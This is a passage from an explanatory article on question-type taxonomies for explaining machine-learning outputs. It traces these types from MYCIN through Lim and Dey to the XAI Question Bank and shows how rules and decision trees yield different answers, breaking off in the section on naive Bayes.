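# Question-type taxonomies for explanation interfaces: how, why, why-not, what-if and when questions about machine-learning outputs

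## Explanations as answers to questions

A question-type taxonomy is a list of the kinds of question people ask about a computer system's behaviour. Designers use it to decide which explanations an interface should offer. Most current taxonomies concern machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The trained program, or model, takes a set of features as input, such as a time of day or a sender's name, and returns a label, a score or an action as output. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, possibly millions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. None of these numbers is a readable reason for an output, and users often do not know which features the model received.

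Suppose that a phone has learned from its owner's habits when to let a message ring and when to hold it back silently. It has access to the sender, the time, the owner's calendar and the sound in the room. One afternoon it holds back a message from her sister, and she finds it an hour later. She might ask any of these:

| Question type | The owner's question |
| --- | --- |
| Why | Why did the phone hold this message back? |
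| Why Not | Why did the phone not ring for it? |
| What If | What would the phone have done if the room had been quiet? |
| How To | What would have to change for this message to ring? |
| How | How does the phone sort messages in general? |
| When | In what circumstances does it hold messages back? |

A true answer to one type of question can be useless for another. Suppose a phone went silent when the calendar showed a meeting and the microphone picked up voices, and either would have been enough to silence it. "You were in a meeting" is a fair answer to Why. But it would mislead the user as an answer to How To, because the phone would stay silent while people were still talking, even if she deleted the meeting from the calendar.

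### Fact and foil

Philosophers linked explanation to questions long before explanation interfaces existed. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and adopted the definition of an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Most authors in his review hold that why-questions ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when the asker doesn't mention the alternative. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. If a phone's owner asks why it stayed silent, silence is the fact and ringing is the foil.

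Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The asker may be wondering why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open the door for her. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is switching on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well.

A known foil also makes the answer shorter. Miller imagines a program that labels pictures of arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. An explanation of why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle" only has to mention the eight legs, because beetles have six. Without a foil, the explanation would have to include everything that makes the animal a spider. Lipton showed that reading a bare "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?" doesn't shorten the answer, because it would still have to contain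 all the causes of P. So an interface with a plain Why button has to find out the foil or guess it.

Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that some why-questions have no foil and are about a plain fact. People ask them out of curiosity, and a good answer follows the causal chain without gaps. They also separate three contrasts that people don't distinguish in everyday speech. The phone's owner could ask why the message stayed silent instead of ringing, why her sister's message stayed silent while a colleague's rang, or why her sister's messages rang yesterday and not today. Only the first question concerns a single input. The other two require comparing two recorded cases, which an interface built around one output may be unable to do.

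The dispute affects how to draw up a list of question types. If every why-question has a foil, then Why is the same question as Why Not with the foil left unstated. Keeping them separate is still useful in practice, because a user who asks Why Not has told the designer what she expected.

Miller's definition is narrow in one respect, since people also ask for explanations with "how" and "what if". He does sort explanatory questions into what, how and why, based on the reasoning needed to answer them. Answering a what-question requires inferring unobserved events from observed ones, a how-question requires simulating a change to the situation, and a why-question requires simulating alternatives to what happened. He therefore classes what-if questions as how-questions. A list for interface designers has reason to separate them, because a user who wants to try one changed input wants something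 different from an account of the whole system.

The philosopher Peter Achinstein took the wider view that to explain is to answer a question, not necessarily about causes, with the intention of making something understandable. On his account, whether an answer is good depends on the asker's interests and background knowledge. Sovrano and Vitali (2021) tried to turn this view into software in *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*. They argue that Achinstein's view covers even a university lecture, where the students know too little to have asked anything, because the professor is answering questions in advance about what something is, what it is for and why it is so.

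A study with more than 60 people compared three versions of an explanation on two systems, one for credit approval and one for predicting heart disease. One version put all the information on a static page, another was interactive but covered only "how" and "why" questions, and the fullest covered more kinds of question and let users type their own. Answering more questions could significantly improve how effective the explanations were. Because the static page also lacked interactivity, any gain over it cannot be attributed to question-answering alone.

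### MYCIN and the expert systems

The practical history begins with MYCIN, an expert system that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules from specialists. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of this work by members of the project, traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a RULE command that printed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. The group realised that a physician could use the same display if it were in English. Randall Davis then renamed the command WHY and added a second one, HOW.

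Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a MYCIN session that uses both the WHY and HOW commands. MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists what it has already established (the gram stain, the shape, the organism's relation to oxygen), and prints the rule that needs the missing fact. A second WHY moves up to the next goal, identifying the organism. HOW moves down to the grounds for something already established. For the gram stain, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

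These commands do not match the current terms. Users entered WHY to ask why MYCIN was requesting information, and HOW to ask for the grounds of one particular conclusion, which would now be called a Why question. The current How question, about a system's general logic, was closer to a typed question such as how the program decides that an organism might be *Pseudomonas*, which MYCIN answered by retrieving the relevant rules.

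Scott and colleagues already thought about explanations in terms of question types. They gave nine examples of explanations such a system should provide, including why it failed to make a certain decision, and advised builders to decide on the question types first. To explain a decision that MYCIN had not made, the program looked for what had blocked the rules that would have led to it. They put "Why did you rule out streptococcus?" in the same class as "How do you know that the culture was from a sterile source?", so Why and Why Not were one type.

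According to *Explanation as a primary task in problem solving*, WHY and HOW became the basis of nearly all later explanation facilities. But when the MYCIN group reviewed the program's unsatisfactory answers in 1979 and 1980, it found that the program could display a rule without being able to explain why the rule held, which made it poor for teaching. The program also did not keep track of the conversation, and it misinterpreted what users wanted to know, because some simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on what the user knew and what had been said earlier.

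Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from Intelligent Systems*, reviewed the research that grew out of such systems and distinguished four kinds of content. A reasoning trace records the steps that led to a conclusion. A justification gives the deeper knowledge behind a step, such as MYCIN's medical reason for linking a hospital infection to some organisms more than others. Strategy covers the overall plan, such as why the program determines an organism's category before its identity, and terminology covers the meaning of the words. MYCIN handled traces well but justifications poorly. The scheme classifies answers by content and does not identify which question a user had in mind.

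### Why and why not in ordinary software

In *Designing the Whyline*, Ko and Myers watched people work in Alice, a programming environment for making small animated worlds. The questions people asked when something failed always took the form "why did" or "why didn't", and 68% were "why didn't" questions. The Whyline, presented in 2004, put both forms into a menu. In the main example, a programmer is building a Pac-Man game, and Pac fails to shrink when the ghost touches him. She picks "Why didn't Pac resize .5?" and gets a diagram of the events that prevented it, which shows that Pac had already eaten the big dot.

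In six matching debugging situations, people using the Whyline took about an eighth as long as people without it. They finished an average of 3.2 of six tasks in 90 minutes, compared with 2.25 for those without the tool. The comparison was very small, with four people working without the tool and five with it in separate studies, and Ko and Myers kept improving the tool between sessions.

Two years later, Myers, Weitzman and colleagues, in *Answering Why and Why Not Questions in User Interfaces*, brought the approach to people who don't program. They used their framework, Crystal, to build a text editor with automatic features like those of Microsoft Word. A user who saw "Teh" turn into "The" could point at the word, press a key and choose a question about the change from a menu. The editor then opened the relevant dialog box and highlighted the checkbox that controlled the change. In a small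 test, people with these menus completed about 30% more tasks and were about 20% faster on the ones they completed.

A menu supplies the missing foil by letting the user pick it from a list. The designer must then choose which foils to list, since the number of things that did not happen is endless. Crystal, for example, offered a question about a misspelling that the editor had left uncorrected, but none about words that were already correct.

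Both tools depended on a log of the program's steps, which a programmer had written and could name. Crystal's designers also assumed that everything it explained was intended behaviour, and did not expect it to account for bugs. A trained model is harder to explain in both respects. Its steps are arithmetic on learned numbers, so the phone's owner would learn very little from a log of them, and she is often asking about the model's mistakes.

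### Context-aware applications and intelligibility

Brian Lim and Anind Dey, whose 2009 list of question types is the best known, started from context-aware applications, which act on information they collect from their surroundings, such as location, movement or noise, without waiting for a command. The phone is one example. *PervasiveCrystal*, by Vermeulen, Vanderhulst and colleagues, describes another, a museum where a visitor waves at a screen to start a film and the lights go out. One rule started the film when the system detected motion, and a second switched off the lights because a film was playing. Later the visitor waves again, nothing happens, and he asks why not. The answer is that the system sensed no motion, and he discovers that the camera is unplugged. Vermeulen and colleagues point out that this question is harder to answer than why the lights went out, because an event that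 never happened leaves no trace to follow back.

Bellotti and Edwards had already argued in 2001, in *Intelligibility and Accountability*, that a system acting on what it infers about people has to show them what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it, which they called intelligibility. In their thermostat example, if the room is hot and the dial shows a reasonable setting, the occupant can work out that the air conditioner is faulty. If the dial is hidden, the occupant cannot tell a fault from a bad setting, even if the machine runs exactly as before. They doubted that sensors could ever capture what matters in human situations, such as whether a manager trusts her assistant, and concluded that the user must be able to step in.

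They criticized a software framework by Dey, Daniel Salber and Gregory Abowd, which kept applications separate from the components that did the sensing and inferring. Applications built with it could not report how they had reached a conclusion, because they had no access to the reasoning. Eight years later, Dey and Lim were studying what users would want such applications to report. Context-aware applications suited this research well because they acted without being asked, used inputs that people could not see, and were sometimes wrong.

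### Norman's two gulfs

In 1986 the psychologist Donald Norman described two gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of understanding what the system has done and whether it is what the person wanted. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of working out how to make the system do what the person wants. Why and Why Not questions fall under evaluation because users ask them to understand an output the system has already produced. What If and How To questions fall under execution because users ask them to get a different result next time. How and When questions can serve either purpose.

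Myers and colleagues noted that many help systems dealt with execution (how to do something), and presented Crystal as the first aimed specifically at evaluation (understanding what the system did). In practice, Crystal helped with both. People who learn why something happened usually want to change it, so Crystal highlighted the relevant control or added a "How can I" question below the answer.

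### Basic terms for explanation methods

A local explanation accounts for one output, such as a phone staying silent when the user's sister sent a message. It may not explain how the phone treats other messages.

A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for example by listing the features that matter most across all messages. It can be accurate overall and still fail to account for a particular case.

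Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. For the held-back message, the calendar entry might get a large number and the time of day a small one.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, usually as small as possible, that would have produced a different output. For example, the owner of a phone that silenced a message might learn that the phone would have rung if her calendar had been empty and the room quiet.

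Researchers have presented both feature-attribution and contrastive methods as answers to "why". Sovrano and Vitali cite the paper on TreeSHAP, a feature-attribution method, which says the method could help a company's agents predict why a customer is likely to leave. They also cite the paper on CEM, a method that generates counterfactual and other contrastive explanations, which describes its purpose as answering why an input falls into a given class. A customer-service agent would get feature weights from TreeSHAP and an altered case from CEM, and only the altered case shows a change that would have led to a different output.

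## The question types and how their definitions have changed

Most lists of question types since 2009 derive from the work of Lim and Dey. Later researchers have kept the short names but changed what some of them mean. Two designers who agree that an interface should support "Why", "How" or "When" questions may have different explanations in mind.

### From five questions to nine categories

In the first of two papers in 2009, Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami started from five questions that a user could ask about a context-aware application:

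- What: what did the system do?
- Why: why did it do that?
- Why Not: why did it not do something else?
- What If: what would it do if a condition changed?
- How To: how can the user get it to do a particular thing, given the current context?

The second paper sorted people's questions from a survey into a larger hierarchy. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Sarah Miller, 2020) summarizes its types as Input and Output; Why, How, Why Not, What Else and What If, which concern the system's conceptual model; and Certainty and Control, which are "non-functional". Input covers the information the application uses, and What Else covers the other outputs it could give. Certainty covers how certain the output is, and Control covers how the user can change the application's behaviour. The hierarchy also had a Situation type, for questions about what was happening around the user rather than about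 the application.

In 2010 Lim and Dey implemented their question types in the Intelligibility Toolkit, software that generated eight types of answer: What, Why, Why Not, How To, What If, Inputs, Outputs and Certainty. It omitted Control and Situation. A program that derives its answers from a model could hardly supply Situation, since the model has no access to anything beyond its inputs.

A year later, in *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application*, Lim and Dey (2011) used the toolkit in Laksa, a prototype that tells a user's contacts whether she is available. Laksa infers her availability from where she is, her movement, the sound around her, her ringer setting, her calendar and who is asking. It added a ninth question type, Description, which explains what terms mean. Its sound recognition used features most users would not know, such as spectral entropy, which Lim and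 Dey renamed "pitch pureness".

Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Why these Explanations?*, then restated the definitions for machine learning in general:

- Inputs: the input values the system is using in the current case.
- What Output: the current output, along with the other outputs the system can produce.
- Certainty: how sure the system is of its output.
- Why: why the system derived its output from the current or previous inputs, typically as the rules that fired or as feature attributions.
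- Why Not: why the system did not produce the foil, given the same inputs.
- What If: what the system would do with input values that the user sets.
- When: in what circumstances, or in what example case, a particular output would occur.

How To is on their list too, but they explain it only through its relation to Why Not.

Liao and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with existing explanation methods and asking which user questions each could answer. They took *How*, *Why*, *Why not* and *What if* from Lim and Dey's types and derived two more from the methods. *How to be that* covers the changes, often the smallest ones, that would give an instance a different output. *How to still be this* covers the changes, often the largest ones, that would leave its output the same. Three descriptive categories (*Input*, *Output* and *Performance*) brought the XAI Question Bank to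 nine. The researchers did not claim that it was exhaustive, and they later added an *Others* group based on their interviews. That group includes questions about what a term means, which *Description* had covered in Laksa.

*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) lists six common types of explanation in system designs: how, why, why-not, what-if, how-to and what-else.

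| What the user wants to know | Five questions, 2009 | Hierarchy, 2009 | Toolkit, 2010 | 2019 list | XAI Question Bank, 2020 | Six types, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The output, or the possible outputs | What | Outputs, What Else | What, Outputs | What Output, Outputs | Output | – |
| What the system works from | – | Inputs | Inputs | Inputs | Input (training data) | – |
| Reasons for one output | Why | Why | Why | Why | Why | Why |
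| Why the foil did not occur | Why Not | Why Not | Why Not | Why Not | Why not | Why-not |
| General logic | – | How | How To | How To | How | How |
| How to get a chosen output | How To | How | How To | How To | How to be that | How-to |
| What could change without altering the output | – | – | – | – | How to still be this | – |
| The output for a changed input | What If | What If | What If | What If | What if | What-if |
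| How far to rely on the output | – | Certainty | Certainty | Certainty | Performance (of the model) | – |
| Example cases | – | – | – | When | – | What-else |
| How to change the system's behaviour | – | Control | – | – | – | – |
| What is happening around the user | – | Situation | – | – | – | – |

### Inputs, certainty and what else

The labels Why and Why Not are nearly constant across the table, but the meaning of Inputs has changed. In Laksa it meant the values in use at that moment, such as the range of pitches the microphone was picking up. In the Question Bank it means the data the model learned from. The phone's owner would learn from a Laksa-style answer that her calendar showed a meeting, and from a Question Bank answer that the model had trained on, say, six weeks of her habits. The arrival of machine learning doesn't fully explain the change, because Laksa already used trained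 models to recognize motion and sound.

The older meaning is worth keeping because, as Lim and colleagues point out, a user who asks why may naively just want to see the current inputs. If a phone mistook a television for voices in the room, the input values would be enough to reveal the mistake. The Question Bank has no separate category for current input values.

Certainty originally meant the model's confidence in one output. Lim and colleagues found that people reason with three probabilities, and they want certainty to cover all of them: how likely an outcome is overall, how likely it is when only some features are considered, and how likely it is in the present case. Their example of the second is the risk of a disease among all men, given that the patient is a man. For the phone, the three would be the share of all messages it holds back, the share of family messages it holds back,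 and its confidence about this message. The Question Bank instead has a Performance category, which covers how well the model does overall. This differs from confidence in one output, because a model that is right 95% of the time can still be close to guessing about a particular message.

The meaning of What Else has almost reversed. In 2009 it referred to the other outputs the application could give. Mohseni and colleagues use it for other inputs, chosen from the training data because they resemble the current input and led to the same or a similar output. Under the old definition, the owner would see a list of alternatives (ring, vibrate), while under the new one she would see a message from her brother that the phone also held back.

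Mohseni and colleagues also broaden the definitions of What If and How To. For Lim and Dey, a What If question specifies new input values. Mohseni and colleagues' 2020 definition includes changes to the data and to the model's parameters, and the system may propose the scenario. Their how-to explanations describe adjustments "to the input or model". This affects who can use the answer, since the phone's owner can empty her calendar but only a developer can alter the model.

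### How and How To

In the set of five questions, How To meant "given the current context, how do I get a different output?" In Laksa, it meant "when would this context take value Y?", and the answer described how the system generally infers Y. For availability, the answer listed the required conditions. For sound, it showed the average feature values for the chosen outcome. Neither answer starts from the user's current situation, so she has to compare the general description with her own case to find out what to change.

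Let *f* be the model, *x* the current input, *y* = *f*(*x*) the output and *y′* the foil.

- A How answer describes *f*.
- A What If answer is *f*(*x′*), for an *x′* that the user supplies.
- A How to be that answer is an *x′* with *f*(*x′*) = *y′*, usually as close to *x* as possible.
- A How to still be this answer describes how far *x′* can move from *x* while *f*(*x′*) stays equal to *y*.

Laksa's "How To" falls between "How" and "How to be that". It describes the inputs for which the model returns *y′*, without reference to *x*.

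Lim and colleagues still used How To both for a "general How To explanation", which gives the full rule set and is tedious to read if there are many rules, and for counterfactuals that start from one case. Both 2020 lists separate these uses. How then refers to the whole model, but the level of detail is left open. One designer Liao and colleagues interviewed would have answered How with little more than "keywords matching", while some users with AI backgrounds wanted the technical details.

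The Question Bank also distinguishes How to be that from How to still be this. Lim and colleagues recommend anchors, for example, as a method that supports How To, but an anchor answers only How to still be this. An anchor is a rule that makes the current output nearly certain whatever the remaining features are, for instance "if there is a meeting and people are talking, the phone stays silent". The owner can learn from this rule that the sender and the time of day made no difference, but not what would make the phone ring.

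### When

Lim's 2012 doctoral thesis used When for the timestamp of an inference, so the answer to "When did the phone hold this message back?" would be "at 14:10". Lim and colleagues mention this definition but replace it. Their When explanation gives the circumstances, or the example case, in which a particular output would happen. That output can be the one that occurred or an alternative.

The new definition of When covers both circumstances and examples, which a designer would have to build differently. A circumstance is a general condition ("during meetings"), which is close to a How answer. An example is one complete case ("last Tuesday at ten, when your brother wrote during the budget meeting"). Lim and colleagues then mostly discuss examples. They contrast When with Why and Why Not, which pick out individual features, and with How To, which changes some features and leaves the rest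 alone. They also contrast it with What If, where the user, rather than the system, chooses the case.

They list three kinds of example. A prototype is a typical case of an output. A critique example, as they call it, has the desired output but lies close to the boundary at which the model would change its answer. A counter-example resembles the current case but received a different output. A counter-example is very close to an answer to How to be that. If the phone rang for another message from the same sister, at the same hour and with the same meeting in the calendar, but in a quiet room, the owner can see what to change. Accordingly, Liao and colleagues have no When category and list such examples as answers to Why, Why not and How to be that. One designer might therefore put an example under When in a menu, while another puts the same example under Why not.

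Neither of the 2020 lists has a question type for timestamps, though an explanation can depend on them. The phone's owner found the message an hour late, and a true account of why the phone stayed silent has to refer to the calendar and the noise at 14:10, not when she asks. Laksa showed the time since the last change next to the availability status, so users did not need to ask for it.

### Miller's three classes

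Miller based his what, how and why classes on the three rungs of Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation". What-questions belong to the lowest rung, association (what tends to go with what). How-questions belong to the middle rung, intervention (what happens if someone changes something). Why-questions belong to the top rung, counterfactuals (what would have happened if things had been different). Each rung builds on those below it, so answering a why-question may also require the reasoning used to answer what- and how-questions.

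Miller's how- and what-questions also differ from those of the same name in the other taxonomies. His how-question is about a particular event, and one answers it by finding the causes whose removal would have prevented that event. For the held-back message, this means finding out whether the phone would have rung without the meeting, without the voices, or only without both. This is close to the Question Bank's How to be that category. The Bank's How category, which covers the model's general logic, has no obvious place in Miller's scheme, which he built for everyday explanations of single events. Miller's what-questions involve inferring events that nobody observed, whereas Lim and Dey's What questions only ask for the output.

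Researchers also disagree about which questions to call counterfactual. Miller uses the word only for why-questions and groups what-if questions with how-questions. Liao and colleagues apply it to What if, How to be that and How to still be this. Lim and colleagues borrow the term "transfactual" for What If, because such a question is about the future, while a counterfactual question is about something that has already happened.

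The disagreement has no practical effect if the user is asking only about the model, because feeding *x′* into *f* gives the same result whether she is thinking of yesterday or tomorrow. It does matter if she is asking about the world. If her meeting had been cancelled, nobody would have been talking in the room either, and the phone would have rung. An interface that deletes the meeting but leaves the voices in place will show the phone staying silent, which is the model's correct output for that input but not what would have happened that afternoon.

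Miller notes that authors use "counterfactual" both for a cause imagined not to have occurred and for an outcome that did not occur, and he calls only the outcome a foil. This distinction is useful with all of the lists. For example, the different output named in a Why Not question is a foil, but the different input described in a How To answer is not.

"Why" can also mean either "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Miller takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone who asks why planets are spherical means "how come?" and needs an answer from physics, whereas someone who asks why ball bearings are spherical means "what for?" and needs to know the designer's purpose. The question-type lists always use "why" in the first sense. A phone owner who asks why her phone holds back messages at all may mean "what for?", and neither a rule nor a feature weight would answer that question.

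### Whether Why questions are really Why Not questions

Lim and colleagues agree with Miller on contrast, because users typically ask for an explanation when something unexpected has happened, which means they had expected a different outcome, the foil. A designer interviewed by Liao and colleagues said similarly that, in everyday use, people want to know how the system arrived at an answer when the answer suddenly isn't what they expected. The designer used the word "how", but the user wants to know why the expected answer didn't appear. The interviews can't show how common Why and Why not questions each are, because the researchers put both on a single card to save time.

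Why and Why-not questions may need different answers even if the claim about people's motives is right, depending partly on how many outputs the system has. If a phone can only ring or stay silent, "Why silent?" and "Why not ringing?" have the same answer. But suppose it can also vibrate, and that a meeting rules out ringing but not vibrating. "You were in a meeting" then explains why it didn't ring, but not why it didn't vibrate. Lim and colleagues accept that a Why answer can be read as a contrast with all the alternatives together, but they warn that it gives little help with imagining a particular alternative, especially in systems with many outputs.

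Akula, Todorovic and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Interaction with Explainable AI Models*, started from the view that users' questions are typically contrastive and divided them into ten types by the contrast involved. "Why X?", "Why X rather than Y?" and "Why not Y?" were separate types. Others covered differences in number ("Why two people and not three?"), objections ("I think the person is not sitting") and what-ifs. For each of 11 kinds of action in video clips, the researchers wrote one question of each type with five candidate explanations, and 55 students chose the explanation they thought was correct.

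The choices differed by question type. For questions like "Why does the model think the person is sitting?", 46% of choices were explanations based on the surrounding scene and 23% were based on direct evidence, such as a high detection score. When the question ended with "and not standing", 35% were based on the scene and 37% on direct evidence. For "Why not standing?", 4% were based on the scene, and half were a type of explanation that the paper's table labels "counterfactual" but its text calls "common sense". Two of the table's column headings have probably been swapped.

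There were only 11 questions of each type, so the wording of a few could account for part of these differences, and the students judged the explanations without having to use them. Still, the results count against merging the types. If every "Why X?" were a "Why not Y?" with the foil left out, similar explanations should have suited both. Most Why questions probably begin with a failed expectation, but Van Bouwel and Weber's plain-fact questions are another reason to keep Why as a separate type.

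### Whether a Why Not answer is a How To answer

Lim and colleagues write that Why Not explanations "are essentially How To explanations". They reason that a Why Not answer identifies the few inputs that separate the fact from the foil, so a user who knows those inputs knows what to change.

For rules, the How To answer is the Why Not answer with each failed condition turned into an instruction. Suppose the phone rings only if the calendar is empty and the noise is below 40 decibels, and that it held the message back during a meeting at 55 decibels. The Why Not answer is that the calendar was not empty and the noise was not below 40 decibels. The How To answer is to empty the calendar and bring the noise below 40 decibels.

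But this holds only if the Why Not answer lists every failed condition, not just the meeting. The two answers can also differ when several rules produce the same output. Suppose the phone also rings for anyone on an emergency list. A complete Why Not answer must then show that both rules failed, but a How To answer needs only one rule that the owner can satisfy, for example by adding her sister to the list. The answers also differ when users cannot change the inputs. Lim and Dey left What If out of Laksa's sound menu because nobody can sensibly set the entropy of the noise in a room.

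Feature attributions break the link altogether, and Lim and colleagues say so themselves: Why Not explanations in the form of attributions or weights of evidence are "not particularly useful" as How To explanations. A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a different phone adds up evidence and stays silent if the total is above zero:

| Feature | Evidence for silence over ringing |
| --- | --- |
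| Meeting in the calendar | +2.0 |
| Voices in the room | +1.5 |
| Message from a sister | −1.0 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The table is a reasonable answer to Why Not, since it shows that the meeting was the largest obstacle to ringing. It doesn't show whether the phone would have rung without the meeting, because it has no figure for an empty calendar. If an empty calendar counts as −1.0, the total falls to −0.5 and the phone rings. If it counts as 0, the total is +0.5 and the phone stays silent.

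Laksa's why-not explanations showed how far the input was from the alternative result in some cases but not in others. To explain why it had not recognized cycling, Laksa used thresholds from a decision tree: the phone was tilted further than the angle in the drawing, and the movement was less vigorous than the value shown. To explain why it had not recognized talking, it showed a bar chart in which most features supported music and only the fluctuation in pitch supported talking. The chart had no thresholds, so users needed the separate How To display to work out how much any feature would have to change.

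A designer interviewed by Liao and colleagues ran into the same limit with LIME, a widely used attribution method, in a tool for managing sales inventory. LIME could attribute a prediction of poor sales to a garment's boot cut, but it could not show whether a skinny cut would have changed the prediction. Lim and colleagues knew of no attribution-based explanation that would let users predict and control a system, which they called a big gap in the research, given how popular attributions had become.

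## Computing answers from rules, decision trees and probabilistic classifiers

Lim and Dey designed the Intelligibility Toolkit for application developers. An application could send it a question and get back an answer computed from the running model. The toolkit had procedures for four kinds of model common in context-aware applications at the time: rules, decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and hidden Markov models. These models are simple enough to work through by hand, so it is easy to see why the question types need different procedures.

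### From question to procedure

The toolkit extended the older Context Toolkit, which Bellotti and Edwards had criticized for hiding its reasoning from applications. In *The Context Toolkit*, Dey and Newberger present this hiding as a benefit to developers, who do not have to deal with the details of each sensor.

The Intelligibility Toolkit lets applications query a model's reasoning. A query specifies the question type and, for Why Not, the foil. An explainer specific to one kind of model computes the answer. A reducer shortens it, and a presenter turns it into text or graphics. Because the parts are separate, a developer can change the display without altering the computation.

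Four question types require no knowledge of how the model works:

- Inputs: read the current input values.
- Outputs: list the values the output can take.
- What: read the current output.
- What If: run the model on the values the user supplies and show the result.

The only complication is that a What If query must not trigger the action, so asking whether a phone would ring should not make it ring.

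How an interface computes answers to Why, Why Not, How To and Certainty questions depends on the model. A rule with exact inputs either applies or doesn't, so there is no uncertainty to report. For a decision tree, certainty usually comes from the training examples that reached the same leaf as the current input. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) shows a small tree for deciding whether to play tennis, with confidences of 75% and 83.3% for two of its predictions. A user who sees only "75%" cannot tell whether it means three examples out of four or 300 out of 400. A naive Bayes classifier computes a probability for every possible output as part of making its prediction.

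### Rules

A set of rules for one output is easiest to explain in disjunctive normal form, where each rule is a list of conditions joined by "and", and the rules are joined by "or". The output occurs if all the conditions of at least one rule hold.

Suppose an application tells people whether an employee is available. She is available if

(her calendar is free **and** her ringer is on) **or** (the person asking is family **and** the room is quiet).

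Otherwise she is unavailable. She has a meeting in her calendar, her ringer is on, a colleague is asking and people are talking in the room, so the application shows her as unavailable.

To answer Why, the explainer needs rules for "unavailable", and the developer wrote only "otherwise". It can derive them by negating the rule above. Both ways of being available must fail, so it pairs each condition that could break the first with each that could break the second:

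1. She has a meeting and the asker is not family.
2. She has a meeting and the room is not quiet.
3. Her ringer is off and the asker is not family.
4. Her ringer is off and the room is not quiet.

The explainer then checks these against the current inputs. The answers are:

| Question | Procedure | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why is she unavailable? | Find the rules for the actual output that hold | She has a meeting and the asker is not family; also, she has a meeting and the room is not quiet |
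| Why is she not available? | Take each rule for the foil and keep the conditions that fail | Her calendar is not free; and the asker is not family and the room is not quiet |
| How could she be available? | Return every rule for the chosen output | Free calendar and ringer on, or a family member asking and a quiet room |

The How To answer includes the ringer even though it is already on, because the procedure does not use the current inputs. The Why Not answer omits the ringer because that condition is already met.

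Negation can make the Why answer much longer than the rules the developer wrote. A set of *n* rules with *k* conditions each produces *kⁿ* combinations before simplification. Two rules of two conditions gave four reasons here, but five rules of three conditions would give 243. A Why answer can still be short because most of these reasons will be false at any one moment, but a How To answer for "unavailable" would have to list them all.

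Hand-written rules can also contradict each other. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) uses the term "negative overlap" for two rules that apply to the same input but give different outputs. An application with such rules needs an order of priority, so the reason for an output is both that one rule was satisfied and that the conflicting rule had lower priority.

### Decision trees

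A decision tree tests one input at a time, and the result of each test determines which input it tests next. Following the tests from the top leads to exactly one output. The employee's rules could produce this tree, written out as its seven paths:

| Calendar | Ringer | Asker | Room | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | On | – | – | Available |
| Free | Off | Family | Quiet | Available |
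| Free | Off | Family | Not quiet | Unavailable |
| Free | Off | Not family | – | Unavailable |
| Meeting | – | Family | Quiet | Available |
| Meeting | – | Family | Not quiet | Unavailable |
| Meeting | – | Not family | – | Unavailable |

Each path through a decision tree is a list of conditions joined by "and", so the paths to one output are already in disjunctive normal form and the explainer can treat them as rules. For a Why question, it returns the path that the input followed. For Why Not, it compares the input with the paths to the foil, and for How To, it returns all the paths to the chosen output.

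The tree and the rules always give the same output, but they yield different explanations. For the colleague's request, the tree's Why answer is that she has a meeting and the asker is not family. It omits the other sufficient reason, that she has a meeting and the room is not quiet, because the tree reached its output without testing the noise.

A decision-tree path can also include unnecessary conditions. Suppose a tree predicts that someone is available when their calendar is free, their ringer is off, a family member is asking and the room is quiet. The path gives all four conditions as the explanation, although the last two would have been enough and the ringer being off can only count against availability.

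Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva use a function of this form to show that the problem can grow without limit. With more pairs of inputs, a path can contain every input even though two are enough to determine the output. Removing any node would make their tree less accurate, so pruning would not help.

In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) found unneeded conditions in many trees from textbooks and research papers, even trees that other researchers had optimized to be small and easy to interpret. Between 55% and 75% of the paths in those examples had at least one unneeded condition. The usual advice to choose a decision tree because its paths serve as explanations is therefore too optimistic.

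The repair takes little computation. The program drops one condition from the path and checks whether any path to a different output has become possible. If none has, it leaves the condition out. In the example, it can drop both the free calendar and the ringer, since every path to "unavailable" still conflicts with either the family member or the quiet room. Dropping "family" would make the path for a meeting and a non-family asker possible, so that condition stays, as does the quiet room.

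Izza and colleagues define a Why Not answer as a minimal set of inputs that, if allowed to change, could change the output. For the colleague's request, one such set is the calendar alone, and another is the asker and the noise together. The second path in the table also leads to "available", but the request conflicts with it on all four inputs, so an explainer that reported those conflicts would suggest that she turn her ringer off.

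One of Lim and Dey's demonstration applications used a decision tree to predict whether an instant-messaging contact would respond soon. In such an application, the user asks Why about a prediction based on the contact's behaviour. If the path through the tree includes a test of how long the contact's keyboard has been idle, a complete answer reveals the result of that test to everyone who asks. Developers of such applications may therefore have to withhold part of a correct explanation.

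### Naive Bayes and weights of evidence

A naive Bayes classifier uses probabilities instead of rules or paths. For each output, it stores a prior probability, which is how common the output is before the classifier considers any inputs. It also stores how likely each input value is given that output. It multiplies the prior by the likelihoods of the observed input values, on the "naive" assumption that the inputs are independent of one another once the output is known.

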